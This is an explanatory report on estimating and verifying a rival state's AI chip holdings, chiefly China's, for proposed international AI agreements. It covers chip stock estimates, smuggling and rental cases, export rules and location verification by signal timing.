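# Locating and Accounting for a Rival State's AI Chips

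## What it means to locate and account for AI chips

Several proposed international agreements would limit AI by limiting AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. A government that signs such an agreement needs some assurance that its rival has not withheld chips. Locating and accounting for a rival's chips means estimating how many it holds, finding out where they are, and explaining any difference between the estimate and the number found. The rivals considered are usually the United States and China, which produce most frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes these two states the founding members of the council that would run its draft treaty. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit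 that argues powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone.

### Chips, data centres and a common unit

An AI chip does simple arithmetic very fast. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used model in 2023 and 2024, and Huawei's Ascend series is the leading Chinese line. An H100 costs roughly $30,000 to $40,000 and draws 700 watts. Data centres are buildings that supply racks of computers with power, cooling and fast network links. Many contain no AI chips, but companies install the chips by the thousand in others.

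Training a frontier AI model requires many chips because it takes so much arithmetic. A computer repeatedly adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers until its output improves, and researchers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The draft treaty would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that one H100, running at half its peak speed, would need 11,691 days, or 32 years, to reach that limit. Ten thousand H100s working together would reach it in a little over a day. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many FLOP as the limit.

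Real projects match or exceed that scale. Training GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 chips, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. In March 2025, the most powerful AI supercomputer was xAI's Colossus, which had an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts of power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that if current growth continues, the leading supercomputer in June 2030 will contain two million chips and need 9 gigawatts.

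Ordinary computers are a poor substitute for AI chips. When they work together, slow links and small memories waste most of their speed, as the Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains. The post puts the largest successful training run on scattered machines at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips.

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is misleading. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would give the same computing performance. *AI Chip Sales*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes the usual method, which is to divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiply the result by the number of chips. The H100's rate is about 1,980 trillion operations per second.

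*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations per second, or just under 0.8 H100 equivalents (H100e). Conversions in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, imply about 2.5 H100e for Nvidia's newer B200. These figures fit a separate comparison in Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which puts the B200 at about three times the speed of the 910C. A state that hides 10,000 B200s therefore hides as much computing performance as it would with more than 30,000 910Cs, and the smaller number of chips is presumably easier to hide.

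H100e is a rough unit because it rests on the manufacturer's specification, while real performance also depends on memory and on the links between chips. The number format can matter too. Huawei rates its later Ascend 950 at 1,000 trillion operations per second in one 8-bit format, about half an H100, and at twice that rate in a 4-bit format. These errors are tolerable when adding up a national total. But inspectors count physical chips, so comparing their count with an estimate in H100e requires knowing which models are in the racks.

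### Why distrustful states might bargain over chips

Progress in AI comes from chips and from better algorithms. Chips are easier for a foreign inspector to count because they are physical objects, whereas an algorithm is an idea and a trained model is a file that someone can copy in secret. Chips are also expensive, specialised and needed in large numbers, and Scher and colleagues argue that these properties make verification practical. Very few factories can produce them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

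The same reasoning favours counting chips over buildings. Many data centres never train an AI model, whereas the supply chain for the chips is narrow enough to watch. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on verification makes this point in recommending that states track chips first.

Computing power, or compute, is only a proxy for what an AI system can do. As algorithms improve, the same number of chips yields a more capable model, which weakens limits based on chips. To address this, the draft treaty would also restrict some AI research, which is much harder to verify than hardware. A compute-based deal (one that restrains AI by limiting or monitoring chips) therefore works best while dangerous AI still needs thousands of chips.

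### Located, accounted for, monitored

People who write about these deals often use "tracked" to mean three different things. A chip is *located* if the other side knows which site it is at. It is *accounted for* if someone can match it to a recorded site, a documented transfer, or proof that it was lost or destroyed. It is *monitored* if outsiders have a continuing check on it, so that they would notice if it moved or its owner put it to a forbidden use.

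The stock is the number of working AI chips a state holds on a given date. An observer can estimate it fairly well while knowing where very few of the chips are. For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses sales figures to put the world total above 15 million H100e. But Epoch AI's separate catalogue of individual chip clusters covered only 10–20% of the world's cluster computing power in early 2025, and about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. Intelligence agencies surely know more than these public sources show, but a suspicious government will still worry about the difference between the estimated stock and the chips it has located.

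Four awkward cases show why the remainder is hard to read.

Chips in a warehouse are the simplest case. Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are plugged in, so its estimate includes crated chips. These draw no power and give off no heat, so an analyst looking for busy data centres will miss them. A delivery note may account for a crated chip, but locating it requires knowing which warehouse it is in, and it could be moved the next day.

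Suppose a state declares that it has 20,000 chips at a military base and lets no foreigners in. The base's location is public and the chips are declared, so on paper they are both located and accounted for, but they are not monitored. The declared number is also uncertain. An outside estimate based on the power supply might fit 15,000 chips about as well as 20,000, in which case 5,000 could be somewhere else.

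Failed chips push the error the other way. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, reasoning that most of the stock is too new for this to matter much. Yet if a country had bought two million chips and 3% of them had broken and been scrapped without paperwork, the remainder would include 60,000 chips that no search could find. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, because somebody might repair it. That closes a loophole for the future, but chips thrown away before the treaty existed would still have no certificates.

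The last case is a chip on the books of a firm that no longer has it. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 amount to roughly 111,000 H100e. Before that count, a seller's records would have placed all of them at Megaspeed. They may have gone to China, though Epoch AI's model also allows for the possibility that none did. US prosecutors allege deliberate diversion in a case involving the server maker Supermicro. They say a front company ordered far more servers than it could store or use, and brokers sent most of them on to China. If so, the sales records for those servers were misleading from the day of the sale.

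If 5% of a country's estimated chips can't be located, some of them will be in crates, some will be scrap, and some will exist only as an error in the estimate. The gap is therefore not evidence that 5% of the country's chips are working on a covert project, meaning a secret state AI effort that runs on undeclared chips. But chips in a covert project would add to the unlocated share in the same way, so the percentage alone can't rule one out.

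A country can "hold" a chip by owning it, hosting it or using it. Epoch AI estimates chip sales, owners and users separately, and its newest estimates, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), cover five leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Chinese customers also rent chips in other countries, which adds to the computing power China can use today. Host governments can inspect those chips or cut off access to them, so chips inside China are the harder problem.

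### What a state can learn alone, and what it needs from its rival

A state can gather some information about a rival's chips without the rival's permission, using what Cold War arms control called national technical means, such as satellite images and intercepted signals. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100e this way, but that smaller sites would be harder to detect. The Washington think tank IFP has urged intelligence agencies to develop unilateral ways of monitoring AI compute, which suggests that it considers the present ones insufficient.

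Other information has to come from the rival itself. A declaration is a state's formal statement of how many chips it has and where they are. The draft treaty would require one within 120 days, listing the location, type and quantity of chips in every cluster above 16 H100e, with serial numbers where available. The state would then have to update it at least every 90 days. A declaration gives foreign analysts figures to check against their own estimates. An honest declaration may still be wrong, because a government may not know about every cluster on its territory, especially those that use smuggled chips. The draft treats a government's search for chips in its own country and other governments' confidence in that search as separate problems.

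Some checks require a person inside the building. Inspectors can count chips, look for tampering and install cameras, and they could start almost immediately with existing technology. But they cannot show that there are no undeclared sites by visiting declared ones. For that, they need a reason to suspect another place, usually an intelligence lead, and the right to go there.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods along similar lines, by whose cooperation each needs. National technical means need no one's cooperation, access-dependent methods need the consent of the suspected state, and hardware-dependent methods need rules about how chips are built, for example so that a chip can report its own location. Such hardware would help most with future chips, since most chips already in service lack it. MIRI also warns that a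 well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key from a present-day chip and fake its location.

### The argument in six premises

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *Plan A*, a scenario running to 2040 that AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to take joint control of new chips, locate nearly all existing ones (98.5%, by the group's estimate), and move them into data centres that both sides can audit. The group calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction.

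The deal is meant to keep each side safe even if the other cheats as hard as it can. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan's text, calls this "trustless". The case that a deal could meet this demanding standard depends on six premises.

1. The total can be estimated. Outsiders can work out, within a useful margin, how many AI chips a rival holds. Without a total, nobody can say what share is missing.
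2. Chips leave traces in trade. Factories, sellers, shippers and buyers keep records, and even a smuggled chip usually began as a legal sale.
3. Large sites can be seen. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips needs land, cooling and a heavy power supply.
4. Secret projects leak. Building and running a hidden data centre takes many people, and some of them will talk or make mistakes.
5. So most chips can be found. This follows only if the methods behind the first four premises fail in different places, so that a chip which escapes one of them is likely to turn up in another.
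6. The remainder is too small to break a deal, or the other side can answer it too quickly. Even a very good count leaves some chips unlocated, and this premise depends on what a determined state could do with them before its rival found out and responded.

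## Estimating how many AI chips a rival holds

Outsiders cannot count China's AI chips one by one, so they add up what China has acquired. For each year and each source of supply, an analyst multiplies the number of chips by their performance in H100e and by the fraction that still work, then sums the results:

stock = Σ (chips acquired × H100e per chip × fraction still working)

Nvidia's H20 is a simple example. Nvidia designed it for China after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023, and sold it there until April 2025. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million. Each H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so together they add roughly 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) if all still work, or 212,000 if 5% have failed.

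Published estimates usually leave out the last factor. ChinaTalk makes no deduction for chips that have failed, and neither does Epoch AI, whose sales data ChinaTalk uses for many of its figures. The resulting error is probably a few per cent, which is small compared with the uncertainties in the other two factors.

### Imports, smuggled chips and foreign-made parts

Legal imports are the easiest source to estimate, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. ChinaTalk puts them at about 463,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Nearly half of that is H20s, and another quarter is H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia could sell in China for about a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from the older A100. Nvidia made the H20 and H800 specifically for Chinese buyers, but it sold the A100 worldwide before the first export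 controls in October 2022, so analysts have to guess how many went to China.

It is unclear how much this total will grow. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200 case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps shipments to China at half of a product's US sales, which gives outsiders an upper limit. The H200 is as fast as an H100 and has more memory. IFP wrote that Nvidia had already made 250,000 of them for China, enough to raise China's legal imports by more than half. But in August the market research firm TrendForce still considered successful shipments "highly uncertain" in *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026). An analyst who counted licences or factory output as deliveries could therefore overstate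 the stock by 250,000 H100e.

Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Chinese companies have also had chips made abroad through intermediaries. In 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). (A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory prints many chips at once.) Huawei turned these wafers into Ascend chips, so a count of finished Ascends already includes them and they don't need a separate entry. Finished chips that a proxy had made abroad and shipped to China would need one.

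### From wafers to finished chips

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had produced AI chips equivalent to about 904,000 Nvidia H100s, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounted for roughly 701,000 of these H100 equivalents, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller firms made the rest. These figures come largely from company reports and Epoch AI's data. Analysts can also estimate production from information about the factories, which matters more as company figures become harder to get.

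The process begins at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which prints rectangular pieces of circuitry called logic dies on a wafer. Workers cut the wafer up and discard the defective dies. A packaging plant then mounts the good ones, two to a chip in recent Ascends, next to stacks of memory. Some packages fail as well. The number of finished chips is therefore:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

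The number of good dies depends on how many wafers SMIC processes, how many dies fit on each, and the yield, which is the fraction of dies without a fatal defect. Yield falls steeply with size because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect rate that leaves 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips good would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies good. By the same arithmetic, about 18% of the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C would work, and about 35% of the 400-square-millimetre dies in its newer Ascend 950. These figures are illustrative because SMIC's real yields are secret, but a modest error in the assumed defect rate would cause a large error in the estimated number of chips.

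That error matters less if SMIC has spare wafer capacity, which it seems to have. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Making the Ascend chips in the firm's baseline forecast would require at most 20,000 a month.

### Why memory sets the limit

The scarcer part is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. An AI chip's arithmetic units sit idle unless data reaches them fast enough. HBM speeds up delivery by stacking memory dies right beside the logic die, with thousands of short connections between the stack and the logic die. Few factories can make it. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, they found memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. US controls cut off the legal supply of HBM to China around the end of 2024, and CXMT, China's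 largest memory maker, is only now expanding its own production.

Epoch AI can estimate Huawei's chip output from its HBM stockpile because Huawei could not legally get more. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the controls took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Huawei then made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. If a fifth of all packages failed, these chips used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 350,000 packages with eight stacks each, of which 280,000 would work at the same failure rate.

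The answer is sensitive to its assumptions. If Huawei had received 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, the remainder would be enough for only 150,000 chips. Epoch AI also believes that smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025, leaving enough for another 150,000 chips in 2026. It infers the amount of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, and calls that estimate "highly uncertain and speculative".

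With the other sources of memory included, Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, almost double the 800,000 of 2025. Those 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), at about 0.5 H100e for each Ascend 950 and 0.8 for each 910C.

| Ascend model | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
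| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends this year. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks because the figure for the 950PR, half of the total, also comes from a press report about Huawei's plans. For the upper end, Epoch AI thinks Huawei will make at most 6% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, or about 1.4 million H100e if Epoch's estimate for Nvidia is right.

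Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. If foreign memory ran out and Huawei insisted on HBM, output would fall sharply before recovering. But Huawei can avoid the bottleneck by using slower memory instead of HBM, as it does in the 950PR. This memory is better suited to tasks like reading a user's prompt than to tasks like writing the reply. Because of this substitution, a chip count based on a perfect record of every HBM stack in China would miss half of Huawei's 2026 production.

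### A worked estimate

The example below puts the ranges for each source into the formula to estimate the number of chips inside China around the end of 2025. It assumes that all of the chips still work and that no finished chips arrived through a foreign proxy. The first two rows use ChinaTalk's figures and the third uses Epoch AI's. Ascends with TSMC dies count as domestic production.

| Source | Low (H100e) | Central (H100e) | High (H100e) |
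|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395,000 | 463,000 | 570,000 |
| Domestic production | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Total | 1,245,000 | 2,027,000 | 3,270,000 |

Smuggling accounts for about 65% of the gap between the low and high totals, although it makes up only a third of the central estimate. Domestic production accounts for 27% of the gap and legal imports for 9%. A 5% failure rate would lower the central total by about 100,000 H100e, which is less than a tenth of the gap between the low and high smuggling estimates.

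Adding up all the low values, or all the high ones, exaggerates the range, since the errors are unlikely to all fall in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives 1.5 to 3.0 million H100e. But they may not be fully independent. For example, a shortage of domestic chips gives Chinese firms more reason to smuggle, so an analyst who overestimates Huawei's output may underestimate smuggling.

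Huawei's 2026 production would bring the central estimate to about 2.9 million by the end of this year, not counting new smuggling, new imports or production by other Chinese chipmakers.

### Why published totals differ

Published estimates of China's AI chip holdings at the end of 2025 range from 1.16 million to 4.6 million. Much of the difference comes from what each analyst chose to count.

The lowest estimate, from the *New York Times* as cited in the chip-industry newsletter post *Weekly*, is 1.16 million H100e, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024. It almost exactly equals the sum of ChinaTalk's estimates for legal imports and Huawei chips. Both sources draw on Epoch AI's data, so they would be expected to agree. The *Times* estimate apparently leaves out smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese makers.

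Adding Epoch AI's smuggling estimate to 1.16 million gives about 1.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk also estimates about 1.8 million for chips inside China, but the match is partly coincidental, because its smuggling estimate is lower (452,000 H100e) and it adds 204,000 H100e from the smaller Chinese makers. The worked example is higher because it includes the smaller makers and also uses Epoch AI's larger smuggling estimate.

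The highest figure, 4.6 million, comes from CSIS, which counted chips rather than performance. It includes 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and 1.9 million Ascends, but CSIS doesn't say how many of each model are in these groups. If the proportions and speeds in ChinaTalk's data apply, the groups are equivalent to about 510,000, 280,000 and 1.07 million H100e, for a total near 1.9 million. H20s and similar chips are 41% of the chips but only 15% of that performance. The total would range from about 1.2 million H100e if the older and slower model dominated each mixed group to about 2.5 million if the faster one did.

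Converting to H100e brings CSIS's total close to the others, but the underlying chip counts differ. For the same kinds of chips, ChinaTalk counts about 3 million and CSIS counts 4.6 million. CSIS's figure was partly a projection of 2025 deliveries, and H20 sales stopped that April. H100e also undervalues the H20, which ChinaTalk considers arguably better than an H100 at running finished models because of its high memory bandwidth. A count in H100e is better for judging how large a model China could train than how many users it could serve.

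Analysts can also check the total by estimating how many chips China's AI services need. A companion article from ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese chatbots, business software, surveillance and similar uses keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. Allowing for idle time and adding chips for training gives a minimum of 558,000. The article then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are busy at a given moment, which brings the total to 2.8 million H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate, which includes rented chips abroad, is also 2.8 million. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because the 20% is close to a guess. The total would be 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%.

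Even an official Chinese figure could be disputed. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's first article cites a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100 equivalents if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

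The totals for chips inside China all exclude the foreign chips that Chinese companies use over the internet. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100e. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in South-East Asian data centres. ChinaTalk's median estimate for all such access is about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish their customers' nationalities, and ChinaTalk had to include a multiplier for deals it hadn't discovered. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) argues that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60% to China's AI compute.

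The answer depends on whether China "holds" the chips on its territory, the chips it uses, or the chips it owns. Counting by territory, the central estimate in the worked example is 2.0 million H100e. Counting by user, with ChinaTalk's median estimate for foreign access, it is 3.1 million. A count by owner would fall between the two, because some of the chips abroad are in clusters that Chinese companies built for themselves. ChinaTalk does not separate those chips from rented ones, but if they were a quarter of the total abroad, the owner count would be about 2.3 million.

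Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute vary in the same way. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a count by territory, based on customs records, in which about 10% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in China. That is roughly twice the share in Epoch AI's count by owner. ChinaTalk's estimate, which includes foreign access, is more than an eighth of the world total. The estimates differ in date and method, but a reader who saw only one could easily misjudge China's position by a factor of two.

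The US government has struggled with the same question. In August 2026, BIS began a review of how Chinese AI companies reach Nvidia chips overseas. *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two lists the agency was drawing up, one of countries where black markets move chips into China and one of countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely. The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that scored nearly as well as the best American systems. Remote use was legal at the time, and it was unclear whether BIS could regulate it, because the agency's powers concern the movement of goods.

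BIS issued a rule anyway, and it took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, and linked data centres count together. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above this level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

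If the rule survives, it should reduce how much compute China rents. It should also make the remaining rentals easier to estimate, because US officials will get figures from licence applications that ChinaTalk had to guess. Smaller rentals will still leave no such record. Some Chinese companies may respond by bringing more chips home, legally or illegally, which would lower the count by user and raise the count by territory.

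Counting chips by territory is probably the best starting point for a compute-based deal, since host governments can inspect the rented chips. But the parties would have to agree on one counting rule, or they might count a Chinese-owned cluster in Malaysia twice or not at all.

### What happens as China makes more of its own chips

The figures above rely heavily on American companies' accounts, which are becoming less useful as imports shrink. TrendForce expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. Domestic production also appears harder to estimate than legal imports. ChinaTalk's low estimate is 38% below its central one for domestic production, compared with 15% for legal imports.

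Huawei's use of foreign parts has also made its production easier to estimate. Epoch AI could put a limit on it because trade in TSMC wafers and Korean memory left evidence outside China. Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out this year. After that, an estimate will depend on how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, how many of the resulting stacks work, what share Huawei receives, and how long each step takes. Epoch AI treats SemiAnalysis's wafer figures as year-end rates and allows five months from wafer to finished chip, and these two timing assumptions cut its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

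China also has reasons to keep outsiders uncertain. CSIS expects it to conceal its manufacturing capacity and yields, and suspects that some of its public computing targets may be meant to mislead. A foreign intelligence service may know far more about CXMT and SMIC than the public does. But while factories are large enough to see in satellite images, those images do not reveal yields.

These errors would matter less if production stayed small. If Huawei can use only Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1 million H100e in 2028. In an optimistic scenario, it produces 12 to 18 million in 2030 alone. A 20% error in estimating 15 million H100e would be 3 million, which is more than the central estimate for all AI chips in China today.

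Chinese analysts can more easily estimate the American stock of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own about 71% of the world's AI compute. All five publish audited accounts.

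## Following chips from the factory to the buyer

Analysts can use Nvidia's reported revenue to estimate how many chips it sold, but its accounts do not show where the chips went afterwards. A chip sold abroad may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that uses it. In Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says that each of these sales creates an opportunity for smuggling. Each sale also creates records that investigators can use to trace the chips. China has obtained restricted American chips since 2022 despite export controls, and those cases are the best available test of how well this tracing works.

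### Serial numbers, customs data and company records

Server makers give each machine a serial number and know which processors they put in it. Someone who finds the number in a Chinese document can therefore learn what the machine contains without opening it. New York Times reporters did this in an investigation that The Straits Times republished as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). They read hundreds of pages of filings to China's central bank, in which companies had listed servers as collateral for loans. The filings did not mention Nvidia, but they gave serial numbers, which the reporters looked up on the websites of the server makers Supermicro and Gigabyte.

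They identified nearly 400 servers at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 3,200 chips. A week earlier, Bloomberg had traced a single rack of Blackwell chips in a Chinese data centre to Gigabyte, according to *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026).

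The reporters could trace the servers because the owners had borrowed against them and had to describe them to the lender. A covert project with state funding would not need such loans. The search also found the servers late, since many of the filings were about a year old or more.

Customs and procurement records can reveal smaller shipments. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the Washington nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) combined Chinese government records, company registers and trade data from South-East Asia. Kondi found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, often as one item in a much larger contract. Kondi also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

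If the chips in those shipments cost about $30,000 each, as the universities' chips did, there were roughly 450 of them, a tiny share of the hundreds of thousands that smugglers are thought to have moved. Kondi counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and says the findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Public records of this kind are good evidence that a route exists but a poor measure of how many chips move along it.

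### Inspections and hidden trackers

Officials can also visit the buyer for an end-use check, in which they confirm that the goods are at the declared destination. BIS uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and companies' own disclosures to decide where to look.

An inspection can fail if the buyer has time to prepare. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say the defendants used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). Chips can also move after the inspector has left. One broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI lists those chips among the alleged smuggling cases. Checking serial numbers would make substitution harder, and repeated visits at short notice would make moving the chips riskier.

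Trackers can follow a shipment between visits. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they considered likely to be diverted to China. A tracker can reveal a transit point or warehouse that does not appear in any document. But investigators need to suspect the shipment before it leaves, and they can no longer follow the goods once someone unpacks them or finds the tracker. Trackers are better for following a few suspicious deliveries than for accounting for a country's chips.

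### Working out a chip's location from its reply time

Location verification would let a regulator check a chip's position long after delivery. Satellite positioning is unsuitable because its signals often cannot get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The leading alternative is to send the chip a message and time its reply.

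The message comes from a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which proves which chip is answering. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and a reply through fibre can't travel faster. The distance from the landmark to the chip therefore has an upper limit:

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

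A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. A radio link can carry signals at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second, so a cautious inspector might raise the limit to 1,500 kilometres.

Suppose a company exports chips to southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore measures how long they take to reply. A reply within 2 milliseconds would mean that a chip is no more than 200 kilometres away through fibre, which rules out China. If someone moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. The smuggler could delay the reply, making the chip seem farther away, but could not speed it up to make the chip seem closer.

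The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s and that advanced chips can already prove their identity cryptographically. That proof needs to be secure, because an attacker who extracted a chip's key could leave a small device near the landmark to answer for the chip while the chip itself ran somewhere else.

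CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, 2026) is the most detailed assessment of these methods. It covers physical inspections, video inspections, chips sent in by post, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip remotely. Only physical inspections and reply timing met its criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the timing system with that of physical inspections. In these simulations, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timing system did. CSET concludes that a timing system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would give investigators useful leads. It recommends that BIS start with a flexible rule while companies test different methods, and that an independent party run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest.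 Investigators would still need physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

CSET also warns that location verification has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. The system could make smuggling more expensive, but nobody knows how much smuggling this would deter. A chip that stops replying may have been smuggled, broken, or cut off from its network. An inspector would have to visit to find out, which is possible only if the chip is still somewhere the inspector can go.

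A more basic problem for a compute-based deal is that timing is imprecise, since a circle with a radius of 200 kilometres can contain many sites. Timing can show that an exported chip has stayed out of China, but it would be much less useful for identifying which building in China holds a chip. Inspectors would need to visit the declared building and then watch the chips there, perhaps with cameras.

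The rival would also have to accept the timing system. In summer 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denies that its chips have such backdoors. A timing system can work without a remote shutdown function, but a government that suspects there is one may still refuse to install foreign software in its data centres.

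### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check on exported American AI chips. By early December 2026 it was close to passing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, and that on 3 December Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, gave the last approval needed to add it.

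The Act does not require the timing method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March 2026 version that also accepts periodic on-site audits and lets the Commerce Department choose the method. That version would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that an owner could prepare for a predictable audit by moving chips in or out, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice.

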